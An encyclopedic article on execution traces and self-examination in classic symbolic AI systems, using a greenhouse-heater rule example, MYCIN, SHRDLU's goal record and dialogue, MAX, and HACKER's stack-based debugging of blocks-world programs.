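# Execution tracing and introspection in symbolic AI systems

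## How a rule-based program works and what its trace contains

Symbolic artificial intelligence is the branch of AI whose programs work with explicit facts, goals, rules and procedures that people can write and read. It was the main approach to AI from the 1950s into the 1980s, and its programs moved toy blocks, advised doctors on infections and debugged other programs. A symbolic program runs in discrete steps, each of which applies a named rule or procedure, so a programmer can add a few lines of code to record the steps as they happen. This record, kept at a chosen level of detail, is called a *trace*. *Introspection* here means a program's examination of its own state, history or code, during or after a run, and does not imply consciousness. For example, a program introspects when it searches its own trace to answer a user's question.

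Randall Davis gave the practical motive for explaining a program's behavior in *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on his program TEIRESIAS. Even an experienced programmer finds it hard to work out by hand how a large program reached its current state, and the users of an advisory program may not know how to program.

A small example is enough to show both what a trace contains and what it leaves out. Suppose the controller of a greenhouse heater has three rules:

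- R1: if there is a frost risk, turn the heater on.
- R2: if the temperature is under 3 degrees, there is a frost risk.
- R3: if the sky is clear and the air dry, there is a frost risk.

Each of these is a *production rule*, an if-then statement that a program applies when its conditions hold. The program stores the facts it has at a given moment in *working memory*. Tonight, working memory holds the facts that the sky is clear, the air is dry and the thermometer reads 2 degrees.

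### Forwards, from the facts

In *forward chaining*, the program starts from the facts and applies the rules they satisfy. This adds new facts, which may satisfy more rules. The *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) describes a programming language built for this. In each cycle, its interpreter finds every rule whose conditions hold, selects one, and carries out its actions.

OPS5 gives every fact a numbered time tag, with higher numbers for newer facts. In the selection step, the interpreter first discards any matching rules that have already fired on the same facts. Among the rest, it prefers the rule with the most recent facts, then the rule with the more specific conditions, and it breaks any remaining tie arbitrarily. For example, suppose the greenhouse sensors report the sky (fact 1), the dry air (fact 2) and the temperature (fact 3), in that order. R2 and R3 both match, and the interpreter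 picks R2 because it uses the temperature, which is the newest fact.

| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that fires | Facts it uses | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R2, R3 | R2 | 3 (temperature 2) | 4 (frost risk) |
| 2 | R1, R3 | R1 | 4 (frost risk) | 5 (heater on), then halt |

The halt is necessary because R3 would otherwise fire in a third cycle and record a second frost risk, which would trigger R1 again to turn on a heater that is already on.

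The programmer decides how much of this table the log records, using an OPS5 command that sets the level of tracing. At level 1, the interpreter prints only the name of each rule that fires and the time tags of its facts, so the log for the whole night is two lines, "R2 3" and "R1 4". Level 2 adds changes to working memory. Level 3 adds changes to the set of matching rules, and R3 appears only at this level. Someone with the level 1 log can't tell whether R3 matched but wasn't chosen to fire, or never matched.

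### Backwards, from a goal

*Backward chaining* runs the other way. The program starts with a goal, here to decide whether the heater should be on, and looks for rules whose conclusions would settle it. R1 would, but R1 needs to know about frost risk, so frost risk becomes a subgoal. R2 and R3 both bear on that. The controller tries R2 because it comes first in the list, reads the thermometer, and has its answer. The structure linking each goal to the subgoals pursued for its sake is a *goal tree*:

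```
heater on?
└── R1: frost risk?
    ├── R2: temperature under 3?       yes (reading: 2)
    └── R3: sky clear AND air dry?     not tried
```

R2 and R3 are alternatives, while the two conditions inside R3 must hold together, which is why the literature speaks of AND/OR trees. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, describe MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, as a depth-first search of such a tree: it follows one branch to the bottom before it starts on the next. (MYCIN's users could move up and down the tree with two commands, WHY and HOW.)

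MYCIN would not always have stopped at R2, though. Most of its rules carried a number for the strength of the evidence, and it tried every relevant rule until one established the conclusion with certainty. The greenhouse rules have no such numbers, so the program treats R2's conclusion as certain and stops. If R2 had been only strong evidence of frost, the same procedure would have gone on to R3, and the trace would contain both rules.

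While the search is under way the program has several procedures open at once, each waiting for the result of another. It keeps track of them on a *call stack*. Every entry is a *frame*, the stored state of one procedure call that has begun: its variables, its position and its caller. At the moment when the controller is testing R2, the stack looks like this, with each frame's caller on the line below it:

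```
0  test R2          condition: temperature under 3; reading: 2
1  establish goal   goal: frost risk; rules still to try: R3
2  test R1          condition: frost risk; value: not yet found
3  establish goal   goal: heater on; rules still to try: none
4  main program     next step: set the heater switch
```

The frames are numbered as in the GNU Project's manual for GDB, a debugger, with the innermost frame as zero. A programmer who pauses a program and looks at its stack learns where it stopped and how it got there. Frame 1 also shows that R3 is still available to try, which the two-line log does not. But the program discards each frame as soon as its call returns, so by the time the greenhouse is warm, the frames for R1 and R2 are gone. The stack holds only unfinished calls, and seeing finished ones requires a trace set up beforehand.

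### Choosing what to write down

Building a trace starts with deciding what counts as one step. In *Explanation*, Davis used a chess program to illustrate three conditions. The steps must be detailed enough to be informative ("picked the best choice" doesn't explain how the program chose), high-level enough to leave out data transfers between the processor's registers, and complete enough to account for everything the program did. MYCIN's designers treated the use of one rule as the basic step. This worked well for diagnosis but badly for drug selection, much of which happened in ordinary program code outside the rules that the explanation routines could not examine.

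A trace can record more than which rules fired. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a "history tree" for MYCIN with an entry for every goal. Each entry holds any question the program asked the user, the rules it tried, and, for each rule that failed, the reason, such as which condition was false. The controller can use this record to answer questions about rules that failed. Other systems store a *support record* with each conclusion, linking it to the facts and rule that produced it.

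Explaining an action from any of these mostly means looking things up. To explain why it turned on the heater, the controller finds the entry for that action, which lists R1 and fact 4. It then finds the entry for adding fact 4, which leads to R2 and the thermometer.

Programs can examine their rules as well as their history. Before trying a rule, MYCIN checked whether any of its conditions had already been established as false. It did this by reading the conditions rather than running them, because running an untested one would have started a new search. Davis and colleagues explain that each function had a template giving the order of its arguments, which let one part of the system read the rules that another part executed. A greenhouse controller with the same ability could drop R3 on a cloudy night without measuring the humidity.

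### Four questions about one heater

*Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) surveys the explanation facilities of such systems and gives three kinds of explanation for the same car repair. The engine has died, and the program diagnoses a clogged fuel filter. It might cite its rule, saying that the engine spluttered and that a spluttering engine may have a faulty filter. It might give its strategy, saying that it checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. Or it might describe the mechanism, saying that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. A mechanic would probably also want to know whether the engine would have died with a clean filter.

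That makes four questions:

1. What did the program do?
2. Why did it take that step then? (*strategy*)
3. Did the outcome depend on the step? (the *counterfactual test*)
4. Why is the rule sound? (*rationale*)

How many of the four a system's record can settle depends on what its designers wrote down and what its rules contained.

The greenhouse log shows what the program did, down to the log's level of detail. R2 fired on a reading of 2 degrees, and R1 fired on the frost risk. An answer that reports this has high *fidelity*, meaning that it matches what the program did. The answer "the heater came on because the night was clear and dry" also fits the facts and the rules, and somebody could easily construct it from them afterwards without consulting the log. Such a *reconstructed explanation* may be useful, but this one misdescribes the run, because R3 never fired.

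Strategy, here the order in which the program tries its rules, is harder to explain from a trace. In the forward version, R2 went first only because the thermometer reported last. Had the temperature come in before the other readings, Forgy's recency rule would have picked R3, and the log would contain the clear sky and the dry air instead of the cold, although the facts, the rules and the result for the heater would have been the same. In the backward version, R2 went first because somebody typed it above R3. Perhaps that person reasoned that a thermometer is easy to read, but the program doesn't record the reason. Davis conceded a similar gap in *Explanation*. TEIRESIAS could not tell a user why MYCIN was asking about something *now*, or why it was asking about that instead of something else. Some of MYCIN's rules listed their conditions in a particular order to steer the search, but the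 system did not mark which rules these were.

Neither R3 nor the trace contains the reason for the rule. A clear, dry sky lets heat escape from the ground and the plants, which can freeze while the air is still a little above zero. If a programmer had written "if it is Tuesday, there is a frost risk", the controller would have applied that rule in the same way and logged it just as accurately.

### When either of two facts would have been enough

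A trace of one run can't settle the question of dependence by itself. Zeller explains in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, which is about debugging, that observing a run yields facts about it, but proving that something was a cause takes an experiment in which the programmer changes the suspected cause and runs the program again. He points out that programmers are lucky because they can rerun a deterministic program as often as they like, which is impossible with an election.

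So rerun the greenhouse, in its backward version:

| Temperature | Sky | Air | Source of the frost risk | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | clear | dry | R2 | on |
| 5 | clear | dry | R3 | on |
| 2 | cloudy | dry | R2 | on |
| 5 | cloudy | dry | none | off |

At 5 degrees R2 fails, but the search moves on to R3 and the heater still comes on. The heater also comes on under a cloudy sky, as long as it is still cold. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither the cold nor the clear sky caused the heater to come on, which can't be right.

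R2 and R3 are a case of what philosophers call *preemption*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, holds back. If A had never taken aim, B would have shot the dictator, so the death does not depend on A's aim even though A's aim led to it. R3 corresponds to B, who never fired. In *symmetrical overdetermination*, by contrast, both processes run through to the effect, as when two bullets strike at the same time.

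In 1973 David Lewis proposed looking for a chain of dependences. A's bullet in mid-air depends on A's aim, and the death depends on that bullet because B has already stood down by then. The backward-chaining controller has a similar midpoint. Its search ends once R2 has established the frost risk, so the heater would stay off if someone deleted that result and the controller did not search again. In the forward version, however, R3 is still a candidate between the two cycles, so deleting fact 4 would only lead R3 to fire and supply another frost risk.

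Another remedy is to hold part of what actually happened fixed. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. If she were a man, she would fail the credit check, and if she had good credit, the bank would still reject her for being a woman, so neither change alone gets her the loan. Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality lets us change her gender while holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. She then gets the loan, so her gender counts as the cause. The same method works for the greenhouse. If we hold fixed that R3 did not fire and raise the temperature to 5, the heater stays off, so the cold was the cause.

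This test needs both the trace and the rerun, because the trace shows that R3 did not fire. It also takes much more computation as variables are added, because the number of possible sets of variables to hold fixed doubles with each one. Three variables give 8 sets, and twenty give more than a million.

When both rules fire, they share responsibility for the result. Urbaniak and colleagues cite a measure by Chockler and Halpern that gives each candidate a responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. If R2 and R3 had both established the frost risk, the outcome would depend on R2 only once R3 was switched off, so *k* would be 1 and R2's responsibility would be a half. The same is true of R3.

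### Who is asking

A grower looking at an electricity bill probably wants to know whether the heater would have come on anyway, and has no interest in time tags. A plant scientist reviewing the rules wants to know why the threshold is 3 degrees rather than 1. A programmer checking whether the halt cut off R3 by mistake needs the list of matching rules or the stack. When the makers of an explanation call it comprehensible, Davis asked, "Comprehensible to whom?" In *Explanation*, he wanted the same facility to teach novices, reassure experienced users and help experts find errors in the rules. He wrote it for people in medicine and said that programmers would need a different level of detail.

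Those aims can conflict. An accurate account of a program includes steps that exist only for implementation reasons, and Davis admitted he was tempted to "dress things up just a bit" for readers without a technical background. He put accuracy first because nobody can debug a program from a flattering account. Southwick warned that an explanation can leave users content with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it.

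## SHRDLU: answering "why did you do that?" from a record of goals

SHRDLU was a program that held typed conversations in English about a small world of toy blocks. Terry Winograd wrote it at MIT between about 1968 and 1972. A screen showed a table with a box, several blocks and pyramids, and a simulated arm that moved objects when the user asked. The user could also ask what the arm had done earlier, and why. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, credited the program with "a simple model of its own mentality", because it could remember and discuss its plans and actions. This model included a list of goals, each linked to the goal it served, which the program used to answer "why" questions.

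### From a command to a record

SHRDLU had a procedure for each kind of goal. Winograd's *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* describes the one for grasping a block, which gets rid of anything already in the hand, clears off the top of the block, moves the hand there and takes hold. Each of these steps is a goal with its own procedure. To clear a block, the program gets rid of the objects on top of it one at a time until none are left. To get rid of an object, it tries to put it on the table or, if that fails, on anything else. Putting an object somewhere requires grasping it first, so the grasping procedure can end up calling itself, with a different block each time. The procedures ran in PLANNER, a language that backs up and tries another option when one fails. The program planned the whole job before the arm moved.

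While the program is planning, its unfinished goals form a stack. Winograd gives the stack for a robot that has to grasp block B1 while it is still holding block B2:

```
grasp B1
└── get rid of B2
    └── put B2 on the table
        └── put B2 at (453, 201, 0)
            └── move the hand to (553, 301, 100)
```

If the user asks why the arm put B2 on the table, the answer is one line up, to get rid of it, and the reason for that is one line further up, to grasp B1. But this stack, like the greenhouse controller's, is empty by the time the user has typed the question, so SHRDLU needed a lasting record.

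SHRDLU records its goals with two functions, MEMORY and MEMOREND. Certain procedures call MEMORY when they start and MEMOREND when they finish. MEMOREND creates an *event*, which consists of the goal, an arbitrary name such as E2, a starting time, an ending time and a reason. The times come from a clock that starts at 0 and advances by one whenever anything moves. The reason is the name of the event for the nearest goal further up the tree that the program is also recording. If the goal came directly from the user, the reason is a special symbol meaning "because you asked me to".

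Only some procedures make these calls. SHRDLU records larger goals, such as putting one block on another or building a stack, but not details such as hand movements. A procedure that fails never reaches its closing call to MEMOREND, so it records no event.

The program also kept a separate list of every object that moved and where it went. From this it could work out any earlier arrangement of the table. When asked what a red cube had supported before the arm cleared it, SHRDLU correctly named a green pyramid, although no event in its record described that scene.

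### Eight questions about a green pyramid

The published conversation has 44 numbered exchanges. In exchange 17 the user asks for a stack made of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. One of the red blocks is a small cube with the green pyramid on top of it. The arm puts a large green cube on the large red block, moves the pyramid out of the way, and places the red cube on top of the stack. Exchanges 23 to 30 are mostly about this job. The tree below shows its goals, with the number of each exchange whose reply mentions them:

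```
the user's request                                    29
└── stack up the three blocks                         24, 28
    ├── put the large red block on the table          30
    ├── let go of it                                  30
    ├── put a large green cube on it                  30
    ├── let go of the green cube                      30
    ├── put the red cube on the green cube            27, 30
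    │   └── clear off the red cube                    26
    │       └── get rid of the green pyramid          25
    │           └── pick up the green pyramid
    └── let go of the red cube                        30
```

In exchange 23 the user asks whether the arm had touched any pyramid before it put the green one on the little cube. The arm placed the green pyramid there in a later job. SHRDLU finds the event for that job, searches the time before it, and answers that it had touched the green one.

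The user then asks when it picked the pyramid up. The program answers "when" questions by naming the main job under way at the time, so it replies that it was stacking up the three blocks. If the user asked when it had built the stack, this method would give the useless answer "while I was building the stack". In that case the program says "before" and names the next main job, or says "just now" if there hasn't been one.

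In exchange 25, the user asks "why?" and SHRDLU replies "TO GET RID OF IT". The record had no event for picking up the pyramid, because SHRDLU records a pickup only when the user commands one directly. For any other pickup, it searches for events in which the arm put the object somewhere or got rid of it, and infers that the arm must have picked it up first. It then adds a pickup event to the record and enters the event it found as the reason. So the first reason in this chain comes from an entry that the program wrote only after the user asked about the pickup. The entry gives the right reason, because the arm can't get rid of a pyramid without lifting it, but a slightly wrong time, because the program dates the pickup to the moment when the arm finished putting the pyramid down.

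The user keeps asking why, and each reply names the next higher goal. SHRDLU got rid of the pyramid to clean off the red cube, cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green cube, and did that to stack up the three blocks. In exchange 29, SHRDLU reaches the special symbol and prints "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO".

The climb depends on a rule about pronouns. SHRDLU takes "that" to mean the action either party mentioned most recently, so each "why did you do that?" refers to the goal in the program's last reply. The word "it" means the action the user mentioned most recently, so "how did you do it?" in exchange 30 refers to the stacking, the subject of the previous question.

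To answer a "how" question, the program goes down one level in the goal tree and lists the goals it finds there. The reply gives six steps in order, three of putting an object somewhere and three of letting go. It doesn't mention the pyramid, which is further down the tree. It does include putting the large red block on the table, a step that Winograd leaves out of his comment on exchange 17. If the user asks how it achieved a goal at the lowest recorded level, the program prints "I CAN'T ANALYZE HOW".

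Small routines turn the events into English. The routine for "put" events combines the verb with the names of two objects, using "to put" for a "why" question and "by putting" for a "how" question. Other rules supply pronouns. Without pronouns, the reply in exchange 30 would have mentioned "a large red block" three times, and the user could not have known whether there was one such block or three.

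### What the reasons leave out

Apart from the inferred pickup, SHRDLU recorded these reasons as the procedures ran, so its account closely matches what the program did. The user could not have worked them out from the finished stack, which doesn't show that a pyramid was ever in the way.

But a "reason" in this record is only the nearest recorded goal further up, and the goals in between can matter. In the simplified procedures that Winograd published, putting a cube on a stack leads to grasping it, and grasping it requires clearing its top. SHRDLU's reply in exchange 27 says the cube was cleared so that it could be put on the stack, and doesn't mention grasping. If the full program worked like the simplified one, the reply skipped the goal that made clearing necessary. Grasping presumably requires a clear top because the hand picks up a block by its top surface, with a kind of magnet, but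 the record doesn't include this rationale.

The record also doesn't explain SHRDLU's choices. The user's request allowed a green cube or a pyramid, and there were two large green cubes on the table. SHRDLU chose the green cube with nothing on it. Readers know this from Winograd's comment, because no event in the record lists the alternatives or the reasons for choosing one.

The record also can't show whether the arm would have moved the pyramid if the pyramid had been somewhere else. A programmer who reads the clearing procedure can see that it would have left the pyramid alone, but SHRDLU couldn't read its own procedures. Exchanges 10 to 12 show the effect of this. Asked whether a block can support a pyramid, SHRDLU answers yes because it finds an example on the table. Asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it finds no example and replies "I DON'T KNOW". Winograd comments that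 the program can't examine its own procedures, even though they determine what it can do. When the user then tells it to stack up two pyramids, it tries, fails, and prints "I CAN'T" without giving a reason.

For the same reason, SHRDLU could tell a user how it had built a particular stack but not how it built stacks in general. Explaining the general method would have required another program to read the stacking procedure and describe it in English.

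In exchange 42, the user asks SHRDLU why it dropped a block that it had never dropped. SHRDLU finds no such event and replies "I CAN'T EXPLAIN A NON-EXISTENT EVENT". This is a strength, since a program that merely produced plausible motives would have supplied one. But SHRDLU treats any action missing from the record as one that didn't happen, which is safe only for actions that it records or can infer. Without the rule for inferring pickups, it would have found no pickup of the green pyramid and wrongly denied picking it up.

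Winograd says of exchange 25 that the system has "some understanding of its own motives". In the same chapter he warns that a program's output can be deceptive, because the program may succeed through a special-purpose trick on a carefully chosen problem. His example in Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "I am" followed by any phrase, ELIZA asked how long the user had been that, and people could be convinced that it understood them.

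SHRDLU did more than ELIZA, because its answers depended on what the arm had done. If the pyramid had been on a different block, the replies would have named that block. But "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO" is a fixed phrase that the program prints when it reaches a certain symbol, and "motives" overstates what were links between goals. The dialogue is good evidence that SHRDLU stored those links and could follow them. Winograd says that users could question the program about its reasoning only "to a limited extent".

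### MAX, a robot with a longer history

Perkins built a second blocks-world program, MAX, at Stanford and tested it on Winograd's questions and 22 of his own (*Memory Model for a Robot*, 1974). MAX didn't read English, so Perkins gave it the questions in a formal notation and later added the English versions to the printed dialogue.

MAX's history is much more detailed than SHRDLU's. It includes the user's commands, the program's answers and the hand's movements, with a reason after each action. The first command, to pick up a big red block, produces 19 entries. Many of the reasons refer to the next step instead of a larger goal. Here, MAX lets go of a green cube so that it can move its hand, moves its hand so that it can grasp the red block, and grasps the block so that it can lift it. Only the lift has the user's request as its reason. If SHRDLU recorded such steps at all, it would have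 linked them to the goal that contained them. Both kinds of reason are accurate, and the answer a user gets to "why?" depends on which kind the designer chose to store.

The extra detail makes MAX's explanations longer. Tracing the pickup of the pyramid back to the user's request takes five "why" questions with SHRDLU and seven with MAX. MAX gives coordinates in two of its answers, and in another it explains that the "grasp status" of its hand had to equal "grasping block B5". When Perkins asks how MAX built a "steeple" of two green cubes and a pyramid, the answer has 25 steps.

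The two programs also give different answers about when they picked up the green pyramid. SHRDLU's answer is while building the stack, and MAX's is while putting the pyramid on the small red cube. Both are right, because the arm had picked it up twice. Perkins had to add a question about the *first* time to get an answer from MAX that mentioned the stack.

MAX handles the question of whether a pyramid can support a pyramid better than SHRDLU does. It has an imaginary copy of its world, where it can act without changing the real one. It tries to put one pyramid on another in the copy, fails, and answers no, giving the reason that a block with a pointed top can't support anything. So a program can learn something about its own abilities by running its procedures, even if it can't read them. But the reason is only the rule that Perkins wrote into the procedure, and MAX can't explain why things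 don't balance on a point.

When MAX is asked why it dropped a block that it never dropped, it replies "I DON'T REMEMBER DOING THAT". This reply is more careful than SHRDLU's because it describes only the history and leaves open what happened.

MAX also records failures. If it is told to "grasp the pyramid" when there are three, it can't carry out the command, so it stores the reason, that the description fits all three, and includes it in its reply. Perkins designed this mainly to help with debugging. Each procedure checks its input and adds an entry to the history if something is wrong, so an error usually shows up in the procedure where it occurs or in the next one. Without these checks, he writes, the program might run through a dozen procedures before detecting the error. The entry usually explained the problem, and when it didn't, MAX was still running and could answer more questions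 about the bug.

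## HACKER: inspecting running procedures at the moment of failure

When SHRDLU failed to stack one pyramid on another, it printed "I CAN'T" and could not explain why. This was partly because of its programming language, PLANNER. Whenever a PLANNER program makes a choice, such as where to put a block, the system saves the untried options. If a later step fails, the system returns to the latest choice, undoes everything the program has done since, and tries the next option. This *automatic backtracking* saves programmers from writing the search themselves, but it also erases the failed attempt, including its call frames and any facts it added to memory. Once the last option has failed, the program can report only that none of them worked.

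Sussman and McDermott (1972) objected in *Why Conniving is Better than Planning* that automatic backtracking encourages inefficient algorithms, hides what is happening from the user, and relies on commands whose names suggest more power than they have. In an earlier version, *Why Conniving is Better*, they argued that any good programming language should discourage structures that lead to bad algorithms. Concealment can contribute to inefficiency, because a program that can't determine why one attempt failed may repeat the same mistake in later attempts.

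Their own language, CONNIVER, leaves backtracking to the programmer and treats frames as data that other procedures can keep and examine. A CONNIVER procedure can finish for good with the command ADIEU, or it can return a result with AU-REVOIR and keep its frame, so that its caller can resume it later for another result. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (Minsky and Papert, 1973), from MIT's AI laboratory, describes one use of these features in TOPLE, a program McDermott was writing to interpret simple statements about a small world like SHRDLU's. When a TOPLE procedure ran into difficulty, it could report the problem to its caller, which could then give advice or try something else. Students were also rewriting parts of SHRDLU in CONNIVER.

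### Code that records its own purposes

HACKER, Gerald Sussman's doctoral project, was a CONNIVER program that wrote and repaired other programs. *Progress Report* (Sussman, 1973) starts from the observation that programmers hardly ever begin with nothing. They patch a program that almost does the job, so writing a program is much like debugging an old one.

HACKER's programs moved blocks on a table with a hand that could lift one block at a time. Their only built-in command for this was PUTON, which put one block on another if the first block had a clear top and there was room for it. Otherwise PUTON returned an error message, which HACKER could read even though it could not look inside PUTON itself.

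It began with one short program, shown here in simplified form:

```
to get X on Y:
    NEEDS: X has a clear top; Y has space for X
    PUTON X Y
```

The NEEDS line is a comment. HACKER's comments record what a piece of code is for or what it depends on. They have a fixed form that other procedures can read, whereas comments in most languages are notes for human readers that the computer ignores.

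Suppose A and B are on the table, C is on A, and the user asks for A on B. PUTON refuses and returns the message "UNSATISFIED PREREQUISITE (NOT (ON C A))". HACKER goes back through the calls in progress, finds the NEEDS comment, tests it, and discovers that A's top isn't clear. It then writes code to meet the prerequisites and patches it into the program:

```
to get X on Y:
    SETUP for PUTON X Y:
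        achieve "X has a clear top", then PROTECT it
        achieve "Y has space for X", then PROTECT it
        remove these protections
    PUTON X Y
```

SETUP is another comment, which gives the reason for the new lines. PROTECT is an instruction that marks a condition later steps must leave alone, and PUTON signals an error if a move would break it. Minsky and Papert illustrate the need for this with a blue block, a green block and a pyramid on the green one. A program asked to put the blue block on the green one clears away the pyramid by putting it on the blue block, which the hand can then no longer lift. One could tell the program never to put anything on a block it is about to move. Sussman's remedy was more general because it concerned goals instead of blocks. The program should protect the known conditions for a goal before working on a subgoal.

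After adding the patch, HACKER does not start again from the beginning. It backs up the stack to the new code and runs on from there, until it needs a procedure for clearing a block and finds that it has none. It does have a definition, that a block is clear when nothing is on it, and it turns this into code in stages:

1. To make sure nothing is on X, take each object on X and get it off.
2. To get an object off X, get it onto something else.
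3. To get it onto something else, choose a possible place and put it there.

The table is a possible place for C, so HACKER calls its original program to put C there, and then A can go on B. The new procedure also works for taller piles, because putting an object somewhere includes clearing that object first. At each stage HACKER leaves a comment that links the new code to the statement it came from. Unlike SHRDLU, HACKER can read its own procedures as well as the stack.

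### The three-block tower

The user now asks for a tower with A on B and B on C, and all three blocks start on the table. HACKER writes a program that achieves the two parts in the order they appear in the definition:

```
to build the tower A, B, C:
    achieve "A is on B", then PROTECT it
    achieve "B is on C", then PROTECT it
    remove these protections
```

The first line works, and A goes on B. For the second line the hand has to lift B, so B needs a clear top, and the clearing procedure tries to put A back on the table. PUTON refuses because A on B is now a protected condition. It calls a routine named BUG and passes it the message "PROTECTION VIOLATION (ON A B)". The calls that led to this point haven't returned, so their frames are still on the stack:

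```
0  PUTON A TABLE       error: A on B is protected
1  get A on the table  purpose: to get A off B
2  clear B             purpose: to set up for PUTON B C
3  get B on C          purpose: second part of the tower
4  build the tower     goal: A on B and B on C; protected: A on B
```

HACKER reads up the stack from frame 0, looking for a point where it could have done something else. In frame 1, a different destination for A wouldn't help, since moving A anywhere off B breaks the protection. In frame 2, a different method of clearing B wouldn't help either, because B is clear only if nothing is on it, and the protection requires A to stay on B.

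Frame 3 contains an alternative. Getting B on C requires a clear top on B and space on C, and the program could have made the space first. Sussman says that a PLANNER program would have tried this and failed. HACKER rules it out without trying it, because the SETUP comment shows that B must be clear in any case.

That leaves frame 4, where the program placed the protection to preserve its first result. Before that step there was no restriction. The tower needs both parts, so HACKER can't drop either and changes their order instead. The revised program puts B on C and then A on B.

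The call that put A on B finished before the error, so the stack no longer holds its frame. HACKER can still trace the conflict to that step because frame 4 lists protected conditions and the comments in its code link each step to part of the goal. An ordinary list of active calls would have shown where the program stopped but not which earlier step caused the conflict.

The error message identifies the failure but not its cause. PUTON would return the same message if an unneeded condition had been protected, and the right repair then would be to remove the protection. HACKER needs the purposes of the calls to distinguish these cases. Running the reordered program is also a kind of counterfactual test, since building the tower successfully would show that theorder of the steps had caused the failure.

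The stack does not show why the program tried A on B first. Goldstein and Miller (1976), in *Structured Planning and Debugging, A Linguistic Theory of Design*, point out that HACKER takes the parts of a goal in the order it finds them. They designed a planner, PATN, that would write a warning into its plan whenever it treated two goals as independent without proving it. A companion program, DAPR, would look for these warnings when the plan failed. In one example, the planner designs the head and eyes of a face drawing separately and gives all three circles the same default size, so the eyes can't fit inside the head. The warning would lead DAPR to the assumption that caused this error. Neither program existed yet, but Goldstein and Miller could work through simple cases by hand.

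### A block moved twice

HACKER can also look for faults in a program that has done what the user asked. Suppose all three blocks start on the table and the user wants A and B side by side on C. HACKER puts A on C first and protects it there. By default, PUTON places a block in the middle of the surface for stability, which leaves no room for B.

HACKER's first strategy for making space is to remove clutter. It counts an object as clutter if no program has protected its position, on the assumption that an object needed there would be protected. A is protected, so HACKER can't remove it. HACKER then looks for another possible cause of the lack of space and finds that an object may be badly placed. It adds a second strategy, which pushes A as far from the middle of C as it will go without falling off. B now fits, and the program reports success.

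But A has moved twice in a row, which suggests that it should have gone to the right place the first time. HACKER checks for double moves like this. When it finds one, it records it for later investigation and lets the program finish.

To investigate, HACKER uses a trace called the HISTORY list. Whenever an object moves, the blocks simulator adds an entry that includes the frame of the procedure responsible. CONNIVER lets the list keep these frames after the procedures have returned. HACKER finds that A's first move came from the goal of getting A on C, and that the second left A in a good position. It then edits the original goal so that A goes straight to the edge of C.

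Sussman insists that this is about more than efficiency. If the user had also wanted D on top of A and E on top of B, the program might have had to push a whole tower aside to make room. He writes that some orderings of the four goals avoid this, but that the problem gets worse when the objects to be placed are towers.

### From a design to a working bug classifier

Sussman says that HACKER "currently shows signs of life" and has written some elementary programs by debugging and patching. At the end of the progress report, he says that the knowledge in its section on debugging is "not yet coded". The tower and the double move are both in that section, so the accounts of them describe how he meant HACKER to reason. Some of the code he prints for the earlier, better-developed parts may not come from a running program either. In the listing for making space on a block, one variable has the wrong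 name, so the code clears the block to be moved instead. This error suggests that he wrote the listing out by hand.

Sussman's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), describes the finished system. HACKER kept successful procedures in an "Answer Library", indexed by the kind of problem they solved, and wrote a new one only when nothing in the library applied. *Toward a Richer Language for Describing Software Errors* (Levitin, 1985) describes how it also learned from its failures. After a bug, HACKER created a *critic*, a rule that checked later problems for the same conflict between goals, even if the blocks had different names. It had no critic for a kind of error until it had made that error once.

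The thesis distinguished four classes of bug, which Goldstein and Miller list with examples. A "brother" is another goal or strategy that serves the same larger goal.

| Class | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite Missing | The program tries to move A while C is on it | Add code to clear A first |
| Prerequisite Clobbers Brother Goal | Clearing B, so that it can go on C, takes A off B | Put B on C before putting A on B |
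| Prerequisite Conflicts with Brother | A sits in the middle of C and leaves no room for B | Choose positions that suit both blocks |
| Strategy Clobbers Brother | To make space, the program pushes blocks together and then removes one, which leaves a gap | Remove blocks before pushing the rest together |

To classify a failure, HACKER compared the state of the stack with patterns for these classes. Goldstein and Miller reproduce a diagram from Sussman's work in which each frame is a box, with time running across the page and call depth running down. They summarize the patterns as cases where one step undoes a condition while another step needs it to hold. An earlier system, PLANEX, checked whether the steps of a plan had accidentally undone something. HACKER could also detect when the plan itself called for the undoing, as it does in the tower.

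Sussman calls the classifier "an ad hoc program" in a passage Goldstein and Miller quote, and says that its knowledge is hard to separate out, display or extend. He hoped the classes would hold outside the blocks world, because they concern relations between goals. Four classes and a few block problems are weak evidence for that. Goldstein and Miller saw "no underlying regularity" in the list, and tried to supply one by treating each bug as a specific kind of planning mistake.

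### What the diagnosis depends on

HACKER needs true and complete purpose comments. Sussman wrote the first NEEDS comment himself, and if he had left out the clear-top requirement, HACKER would have found no false prerequisite when PUTON reported an error. An unnecessary prerequisite would be harder to notice because it would cause no error. If the comment also required Y to be on the table, HACKER would write code to meet that requirement, and the program would move Y to the table every time. HACKER's own comments are safer because it writes them together with the code they describe. Even these can mislead it when a person has a purpose that no program has recorded. If the user wants a block to stay where it is but nothing protects it, HACKER will treat it as clutter.

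HACKER also needs a signal that something has gone wrong, whether from PUTON, from a strategy that has run out of options, or from the check for double moves. In *The Evolution of Procedural Knowledge*, Miller (1975) classes HACKER's debugging as "process driven" because it works from the state of the program at the moment of an error. He contrasts it with MYCROFT, Ira Goldstein's program for debugging drawings, which compares the result with a description of what the programmer wanted.

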